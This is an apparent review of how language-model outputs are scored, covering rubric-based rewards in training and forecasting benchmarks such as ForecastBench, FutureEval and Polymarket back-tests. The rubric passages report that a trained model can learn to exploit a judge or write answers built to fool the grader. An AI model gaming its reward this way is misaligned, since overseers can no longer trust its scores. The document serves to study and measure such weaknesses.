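The weights in a sum can be misleading even before training begins. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence in systems that use a judge's confidence that a criterion holds instead of a yes or no. If meeting one criterion typically raises the judge's score by 20 points and meeting another raises it by 5, the first has four times the influence.

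Equalizing the criteria made the rankings worse. With one judge, the share of groups of answers in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a 5-point difference to match a 20-point one also stretches its noise. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how much any one criterion could separate two answers.

Another approach keeps the sum but changes which criteria it includes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on science rubrics in the ordinary way. The training judge's score kept improving, but a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell by about 22 points. They then dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score was up to 7 points higher than without dropout, but it still fell substantially from its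 peak.

A formula can also count unnecessary material against an answer. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine coverage with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. In its simplest form, the score is the harmonic mean,

2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

Under the harmonic mean, an answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.60. An ordinary average would give the first answer 0.55, so under the harmonic mean a high value on one measure does much less to offset a low value on the other.

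After training on coverage alone, the model beat its original version in only 10.6% of medical comparisons. After training with the new formula, it won 68.0%, with similar coverage and much shorter answers. Some of this improvement must come from checking correctness and necessity, which training on coverage alone did not do. But when Ryu and colleagues added criteria for both qualities to the ordinary sum, precision was still lower than with the new formula.

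*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for questions about images that more directly limits how much strength on some criteria can make up for weakness on others. An answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise the score is a weighted sum. Across three sets of training data, models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models trained by checking only the final answer. The two methods differed in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to the essential criteria alone.

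These experiments count against rules that let easy points make up for missing essential ones, not against mechanical rules in general. Ryu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues use formulas that are fixed in advance and that code applies the same way every time. In medicine, an overall score from a judge also did better than a weighted sum, but it had its own weaknesses, which a model could learn to exploit.

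Yu and colleagues also use code wherever a criterion has a definite answer. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, without seeing the correct value, and code compares the two. On ordinary answers, this method was no more accurate than letting the model judge everything (95.0% against 95.3%). But on answers designed to fool the grader, it wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model alone. This difference, which a test on ordinary answers would have missed, matters in training because the model being trained can learn to produce answers that fool the grader.

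## Tests on settled questions: base rates, pooling and recalibration

Forecasts are easier to check than grades because the event eventually happens or it doesn't. But this may take months, so researchers often use back-tests, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes are already known to the researchers but, they hope, not available to the model.

### Six models against a constant forecast

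*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. Each model was given only the question and produced a probability without searching for information. The most useful results come from the roughly 1,500 questions that settled after June 30, 2025, because the answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. The paper compared the models with a rule that gives every question the same probability, the share of these later questions that ended in "yes".

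| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 |
| Constant base rate | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 |

The four Claude models beat the constant forecast by 11% to 15%. Qwen2.5-32B's small lead could be due to chance, and Qwen2.5-7B did significantly worse than the constant forecast. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though about 480 of its 1,152 questions had settled before its training data ended. Stronger models than these have appeared since.

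The comparison gives the rule one advantage, because nobody could have known the base rate of these questions in advance, but this probably made little difference. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 37% of the older questions and 31% of the newer ones ended in "yes", assuming that "no" was the more common answer in both periods. Someone who applied the older rate to the newer questions would have been off by 6 percentage points, which adds only about 0.003 to the Brier score.

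The ban on searching was a much larger handicap for the models, because it kept recent facts from them. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their forecasting system on 64 questions that were still open at the time. It scored 0.100 with search but 0.361 without, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

But one rate for all questions is about the weakest rule anyone could choose. A separate rate for each type of question would be harder to beat.

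### The Murphy decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide a Brier score into three parts. Sort N forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and the event happens in a share qₖ of them. If q is the overall base rate, then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = sum over groups of (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − qₖ)²;
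- resolution = sum over groups of (nₖ / N) × (qₖ − q)²;
- uncertainty = q(1 − q).

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. It is zero if events happen as often as forecast at every probability, so that events given a 70% chance, for example, happen 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

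In the earlier example of 100 cases, 40 had a forecast of 0.6 and 60 had a forecast of 0.1, and both forecasts matched the observed rates. Reliability was therefore 0, resolution was 0.06 and uncertainty was 0.21, so the score was 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. If the forecaster had said 0.8 instead of 0.6, resolution would have stayed the same, but reliability would have risen to 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016 and the score to 0.166.

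A constant forecast at the base rate has a reliability error and a resolution of zero, so a model beats it only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error. For Claude Opus on the newer Polymarket questions, the score was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Poor calibration cancelled about a third of what the model gained by telling questions apart. Perfect recalibration would have improved the score to 0.181, but to improve further, the model would have had to tell questions apart better.

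### KalshiBench and the meaning of "confidence"

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports a worse result for language models. The test, KalshiBench, used 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi, of which 40% ended in "yes". Always forecasting 40% would have scored 0.240. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227, but the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. Nel concludes that most models did worse than uninformed guessing.

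However, the scores of those four models are hard to trust. Each model had to give a yes-or-no answer and then its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If these figures were probabilities of "yes", they would predict "yes" almost every time and be right about 41% of the time, but the model's yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time. It probably often gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so a "no" with 90% confidence counted as a 90% forecast of "yes".

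The same check raises doubts about the other three low scorers. Their stated probabilities, taken literally, would have made them right 46% to 52% of the time, but their actual answers were right 64% to 67% of the time. Only Claude's probabilities and answers roughly agree, so it is safer to compare the answers alone. All five models did better than the rule of always answering "no", which would have been right 60% of the time, but the lead was again modest, with the best model right 69% of the time.

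### Whether models neglect base rates

People often give too little weight to a base rate when they have vivid details about the case. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, describe something similar in language models. They asked four models 150 settled questions, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts from before each question's creation. Without news, one model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6050 on June 13. After reading headlines about record highs, it raised this to 54% and was wrong. On another question, a model first pointed to precedent against tariffs above 150%, then wrongly predicted them after reading that they were likely.

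These are selected examples, and news didn't make every model worse. GPT-5's accuracy rose or stayed the same in all six topics, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment. With only 25 questions per topic, much of this variation could be chance. The study's Brier scores are even less informative, because they seem to have the same problem as KalshiBench's. For example, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news but had a Brier score of 0.40.

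Even if models neglect base rates, telling them to start from one may not help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) cites two studies of older models. In one, teaching PaLM 2 the methods of top forecasters, including the use of base rates, did not improve on a basic prompt. The other tested 38 variations of a prompt. Most made little difference, and some that asked for explicit Bayesian reasoning lowered accuracy.

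Murphy also put the base rate in the prompt. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from data series such as share prices and temperatures. For the data-series questions, the prompt gave the rate for that source and type of question. The rate hardly affected a system that could search for information. But in an earlier version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro without search did much worse when given the rate. Its Brier score went from 0.16 to 0.23, while submitting the rate as the forecast would have scored 0.17.

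It is not clear why the number was so harmful, and a single result from a version that Murphy has since revised is weak evidence. The rates also came from all available ForecastBench questions, so the rule benefited from some hindsight. Still, giving a model a good base rate does not guarantee that the model will use it well. A formula that combines the rate with the model's forecast would at least give the rate a known weight.

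### Differences between topics

A model's Brier score can be low on a topic only because the base rate there is extreme. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5's scores on four KalshiBench topics with the scores from forecasting each topic's base rate. "Mentions" are questions about whether someone will say a certain word or phrase.

| Topic | Questions | Share "yes" | Base-rate score | Claude Opus 4.5 |
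|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 83 | 34.9% | 0.227 | 0.193 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36.2% | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| Elections | 24 | 20.8% | 0.165 | 0.172 |
| Mentions | 19 | 36.8% | 0.233 | 0.357 |

Claude scored better on elections than on sports, but it beat the base rate only on sports and entertainment. It did far worse than the base rate on mentions, although 19 questions are too few to establish much.

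The models' strengths also vary by study and by model. In the Polymarket test, sports was the worst topic for three of the four Claude models. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Such a large gap between two versions of the same model suggests that results from so few questions are unstable.

Finance is a more consistent weakness. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench in overlapping groups. The best forecaster in each group scored between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics but between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance, hardly better than answering 50% to every question. This may be due more to the difficulty of finance than to a flaw in language models, since share prices are hard for anyone to predict.

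### Why back-tests mislead

A back-test is fair only if the model has no access to the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how often this condition fails.

Sometimes the fact that a question has settled reveals its answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can rule out "yes", because that answer could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set, and 10% in another, had settled early in a way that revealed the answer. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

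Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a related problem, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of one such set correctly.

Search engines can also reveal the outcome, even when researchers restrict the dates. A page may carry its original date after its owner has updated it. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about a company's shares as of July 2024, it returned the July 2025 price from a live display on a web page. Even correctly dated pages can be a clue. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics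 only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

Such leaks can make a mediocre forecaster look excellent. On 1,610 questions that Alur and colleagues built from prediction markets, the open-weight model OSS-120b scored 0.108, better than every other model they tried. They then found that 17% of its searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

Even without a search engine, a model may have seen the outcome in its training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage from leakage through the inputs. Researchers usually rely on the developer's stated training cutoff, but developers don't guarantee that date. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe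 Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit.

Models also can't reliably ignore information when told to. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a 2026 study, found a 52% gap in forecasting performance between models told to ignore information they had and models that did not have it.

Leaked outcomes help a model but not a base rate computed from older cases, so they make the model's judgment look better than it is. They distort comparisons with human forecasters in the same way. A model may also find published human forecasts and copy them, in which case matching the humans is weak evidence of its own forecasting skill.

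### Claims of parity with top forecasters

In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that a language-model system had slightly beaten the human crowd on 177 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The system scored 0.0934 and the crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. But the system had scored 0.0999 before its forecasts were recalibrated, and the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result, and the search engine may have revealed outcomes to the system.

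The case is stronger for the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the forecasts and searches for facts that might settle them. A fixed formula then moves the resulting probability further from 50%. Alur and colleagues compared the system on 498 ForecastBench questions with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

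| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten copies | 0.1140 |
| After the supervisor's search | 0.1125 |
| After the fixed formula | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 0.1110 |

The final formula moved the system from behind the superforecasters to ahead of them. Alur and colleagues also applied the same correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that suited them best, and the system still came out ahead. However, its original lead, before the superforecasters' forecasts were corrected, was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the test showed neither that the system was better nor that the two were equally good.

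Alur and colleagues also took leakage more seriously than most. They estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the cutoff. When they removed every response that a detector had flagged, the score of an earlier stage of the system changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the detector had missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a manual check. Even a low rate per result can affect many questions. If a forecast draws on 20 results and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9835²⁰, or 28%.

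The measured leakage seems too small to explain the whole result. But the system's lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0034, and the superforecasters made their forecasts before anyone knew the answers. On the harder market questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111.

### Averaging and pooling

In the AIA Forecaster, averaging ten forecasts also worked better than having a language model combine them. The average scored 0.1140 (lower is better), compared with 0.1191 when a model picked the best of the ten and 0.1168 when a model read them all and wrote its own forecast. Like human experts, the models were useful for producing forecasts but worse than averaging at combining them. Alur and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

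The supervisor did beat the average, but it had the advantage of being able to look for new facts, which the other two combiners could not do. Its revision replaced the average only when it reported high confidence. It therefore worked much like a broken-leg override. The result may not generalize, since Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary tests and found it worse than a simple average.

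There are two common formulas for combining the probabilities p₁ and p₂ from two models. Linear pooling takes a weighted sum,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂.

Log-odds pooling does the same after converting each probability to log-odds,

log[p / (1 − p)] = w₁ log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] + w₂ log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)].

If one model assigns a probability of 0.6 and another assigns 0.9, linear pooling with equal weights gives 0.75. Log-odds pooling instead averages their log-odds, 0.41 and 2.20, to get 1.30, which converts back to a probability of 0.79. Log-odds pooling gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 1, which helps if those forecasts reflect real knowledge but hurts if they are mistakes.

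Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models combined could match a stronger one. They sorted their 70 forecasters into 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and combined every pair that did not include the group's best forecaster. They chose the weights using half the questions and tested them on the rest. At least one pair matched or beat the best forecaster in 11 groups with linear pooling and in 8 with log-odds pooling.

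Those counts overstate how well pooling works, because each group had about 70 pairs and Peng and colleagues identified the successful ones after seeing the test results. Across all 1,121 pairs, linear pooling with fitted weights matched or beat the group's best forecaster for 28% of pairs, compared with 6% for a simple average. It did at least as well as both members of the pair in 96% of cases, compared with 66% for the simple average.

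Fitted weights had a clear advantage here, unlike in most of Dawes's examples. They were fitted to two predictors on at least 500 questions, far more than the 15 or 20 cases per predictor that Dawes thought necessary. The weights also did not have to add up to 1, so they could correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought little further improvement.

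Pooling works best when the forecasters know different things. On the newer Polymarket questions, the four Claude models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.75, so averaging them would probably not remove much error. By contrast, a combination of the AIA Forecaster (one-third of the weight) and the market price (two-thirds) scored 0.106 on the harder market questions, better than either alone.

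### Recalibration

The usual formula for recalibration, Platt scaling, is

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b,

where p is the original forecast and p′ is the new one. If a is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is less than 1, they move toward it. Changing b shifts all the forecasts up or down.

The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3, a value from a theoretical paper, and b = 0, rather than fitting a and b to past forecasts. The pooled forecast of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises the odds to the power of √3, which gives odds of about 6.7 to 1. The new forecast is 6.7 / 7.7 = 0.87.

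If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.063 to 0.017. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.563 to 0.757. The change is worthwhile only if such events happen more than 81% of the time, by the midpoint rule for overrides. The change therefore helps a forecaster who is too cautious but hurts one who is well calibrated.

Language models can err in either direction. Alur and colleagues found that their model's forecasts stayed too close to 50%, while the Cedar system for young diabetes patients greatly overstated the risk of rare outcomes. Applying the √3 correction to Cedar's forecasts would have made many of them worse. The past forecasts used to fit the formula must also resemble the new ones. When Alur and colleagues fitted it to a different set of questions, their system scored 0.1104, better than with no correction (0.1140) but worse than with the fixed √3 (0.1076).

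Metaculus tested Platt scaling on bots that had competed in its tournaments during the first half of 2025. It improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The improvement on yes-or-no questions is about half the lead that the best Claude model had over the base rate on Polymarket, and Platt scaling requires only a short calculation after the model has finished. But Murphy saw only small improvements with Kimi K2.5 and no clear overall improvement with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

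### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

The system in Murphy's study, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, combines judgment and rules. A language model searches for information in up to ten steps. At each step it updates a structured record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system repeats this process five times and combines the five forecasts with a formula.

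On questions from prediction markets, keeping the record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from 0.045 to 0.025 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.044 to 0.028, but it did not improve GPT-5.4's. The Gemini models' five forecasts of the same question also varied much less, so part of the benefit may have come from consistency. These scores are very low because the prompt included the market price.

Despite the system's name, the model chooses each new probability by judgment. Murphy also tried a version that was closer to a mechanical rule. The model estimated how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not, and Bayes's formula combined the estimates:

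new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

This version was less accurate than letting the model choose the probability, possibly because the simple form of the formula treats every piece of evidence as independent. If two articles repeat the same rumor and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the formula multiplies the odds by 9. A reader who notices that the articles share a source would multiply them by less.

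Murphy compared the full system with a rule that used no language model. The rule submitted the market price for market questions and the base rate for data-series questions. Of the four systems compared, only Murphy's beat this rule by a significant margin overall. It was clearly better on the data series, scoring 0.139 against the rule's 0.174, but its lead over the price on the market questions could have been due to chance.

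Even on the data series, some of the system's performance came from a formula. According to the earlier version of the paper, the language model had trouble interpreting raw temperature records. For temperature questions, a fifth of the data-series set, the system skipped the model and submitted an estimate based on similar past days. Xu and colleagues cite a study with a similar result for numerical forecasting, in which removing the language model from several systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

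## Live tournaments: model forecasts against market prices and top human forecasters

In a live tournament, forecasters submit their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. This avoids the main weakness of back-tests, where web pages or training data can leak the answer. However, results take longer to arrive, and a model can still copy somebody else's forecast.

### ForecastBench and FutureEval

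In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the organizers publish new yes-or-no questions every two weeks, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer them. Market questions come from sites such as Polymarket, and each needs one probability. Data-series questions follow a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and teams forecast each one for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every language model.

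The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots that use language models to research and answer questions without human help. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. The 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

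Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It picks these bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is then

100 × ln(b / h),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the professionals gave it. If the bots said 0.60 and the professionals said 0.66, the bots score −9.5. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

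### Bots against professional forecasters

The bot team has trailed the professionals in all six comparisons so far, but the gap has almost disappeared.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
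| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 would mean one only 0.3% lower. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap was far from significant (p = 0.935). The interval in the last row is estimated from that p-value. It is wide enough that either team could be several points better, so the result does not prove that they are equal.

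The professionals still had an advantage as individuals. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. In spring, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numeric answers but lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, while the summer contest was still running. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

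### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The gaps between these systems and superforecasters could easily be due to chance, but the p-values are weaker evidence that no gap exists, especially for the systems with lower values.

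Cassi's system, the leading entry, was also the first AI system from a named team to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. It searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model, rather than a formula, then produces the final probability after reading the others' reasoning.

Counting only data-series questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but early positions can change. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions settled.

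The institute cautioned that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so comparing them with current systems requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also said that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. Alexander considers it an open question how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. On traditional questions, the live evidence suggests that the best systems and top human forecasters are roughly equal.

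### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputed the claim of parity within days. It has a commercial interest in showing that superforecasters are still ahead, but its criticisms are specific and some are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's human forecasts all came from one round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, about eight superforecasters answered each question. Even a basic client project uses at least 16, and they can revise their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench may well understate what superforecasters can do, since earlier research found that teams beat individuals.

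FutureEval does not have this problem, because its professionals make new forecasts each season and can talk to one another. Good Judgment said in July that those professionals led the bots "by a large margin". That fairly described most earlier seasons, but not the spring and summer results, which Metaculus published later. Good Judgment also says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small.

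Good Judgment also doubts that ForecastBench uses the right questions. Some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, depend heavily on statistics that are easy to look up. Developers also know the data-series templates and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. The company's clients more often ask about new situations with little data. Parity on ForecastBench may not extend to such questions, although outsiders cannot easily check the company's own record on them.

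Its most important objection for the comparison with rules is that some systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters a price with each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the price it was given.

### Submitting the market price

Copying the market price is a very good mechanical rule that requires no research or language model, though it may be a poor way to demonstrate skill. If a system that does extensive research can't beat this rule on a set of questions, the research has added nothing to accuracy on them.

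Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench entries with this rule. The analysis covers 527 entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions. For each question it computes

(p − y)² − (m − y)²,

where p is the entry's forecast, m is the market price and y is the outcome. A negative average means that the entry beat the price.

By this measure, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because a few of 527 entries would seem to beat the price by luck alone.

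Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with averages of −0.022 and −0.017. Each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it ranked high on market questions.

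The price in Dominus's formula is from the day forecasts were due, but the price forecasters saw was ten days older. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. An entry that copied the older price exactly would therefore have done worse than the newer price, and might have been among the 442. Only a bot with internet access could have looked up the newer price.

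Dominus also works out where someone who copied the older price would appear on the leaderboard. ForecastBench converts an adjusted Brier score B into a "Brier Index",

100 × (1 − √B),

so always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50. For the older price, B is about 0.0845 and the index is 70.93. An index of 70.93 does not mean that 70.93% of the forecasts were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives the example of someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. That person always leans the right way but has an index of only 51.

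| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

For the first two rows, the institute ran its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, the models did hardly better than answering 50% every time. With it, they gained about 16 points, but they would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged, since their adjustments raised the Brier error from about 0.085 to 0.102. These models lacked the research tools that many competing systems have, so they had little basis for knowing when the market was wrong.

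Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the older price. This count includes small differences that could be due to chance, but it may be the fairer figure because it uses the price that forecasters saw.

### Limits of the comparison with prices

Dominus, a pseudonymous author, posted the analysis on a forum, but the post explains its method in detail and uses public data. The pool covers 33 rounds of forecasts and includes many old models, so the 442 losing entries are a poor guide to the best current systems. Cassi's system leads the older price by nearly six points, which suggests that a strong system can improve on a market price.

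The superforecasters' result is also uncertain, because only 57 of their market questions have settled. Their index is not comparable over time because it depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. It fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August as the pool became harder, even though their forecasts had not changed.

A forecast close to the market price does not prove that a system copied it. One of the top 30 entries had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the price, but about half of all market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any well-informed forecaster would probably give a similar number. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

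The main limitation of this evidence is that the price combines the judgments of many people who trade or forecast on the site. Submitting the price is a mechanical rule, but its success is little evidence of whether formulas weigh facts better than judgment does. It suggests instead that a single model should be reluctant to change a number that already pools many opinions. Murphy's system did not clearly beat the price either, which supports the same conclusion.

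Skilled forecasters can sometimes beat market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the election for 16 races. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided. Races on the same election night tend to swing together, so these 16 provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated events would. About two-fifths of the gap came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%.

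The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions by the US Federal Reserve since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, while the superforecasters beat it. The AI's explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based estimates. The AI's results came from a back-test, and the sample is small because the Federal Reserve schedules only eight policy meetings a year.

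### Simple rules for data-series questions

Data-series questions have no market price to copy, so the obvious simple rule is a naive statistical forecast, which computes how often the series has risen or fallen by the required amount in the past. The institute's report on parity compares AI systems with superforecasters on these questions, but not with such a rule.

That comparison would be more useful. As Good Judgment points out, nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do that. A language model that beats superforecasters at such a task may still forecast less accurately than a short statistical program.

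The best available evidence is Murphy's back-test. The system clearly beat the base rate on data-series questions, though it relied on a formula for the temperature questions. Forecasts designed for each type of series would be harder to beat in a live test.

### Habits of successful bot makers

Many bots that rely on a model's judgment also use mechanical steps. After the fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus received survey answers from 39 bot makers, of whom 29 had won prizes. Three mechanical habits were common among the winners or went with higher scores:

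- **Averaging:** 86% of the winners combined several forecasts for each question.
- **Explicit base rates:** six of the top 15 winners calculated base rates rigorously, compared with one of the other 14 (correlation with score 0.38).
- **Capping:** seven of the top 15 set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts, compared with four of the other 14 (correlation 0.48).

About a third of the winners also had their bots look up similar questions that had already settled, while none of the ten non-winners did.

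Capping is a crude form of recalibration. Suppose a bot lowers a forecast of 0.99 to a cap of 0.95. Under the scoring rule, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.95) = 4.1 points less if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) = 161 points more if it doesn't. The cap therefore helps on average unless forecasts of 99% come true more than 97.5% of the time. A bot that sometimes misreads a question or mixes up its units may not be that reliable.

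These correlations come from a small sample and do not show that the habits caused the higher scores. People who calculate base rates carefully may also test their code more thoroughly or spend more on research. The typical winner made about 28 calls to language models per question, compared with seven for non-winners.

The next survey, conducted after the spring 2026 tournament, drew 58 responses, and Metaculus analyzed the 48 from bot makers in the main contest. Four of the 33 tests gave p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, so the choice of model may matter more than any of these habits.

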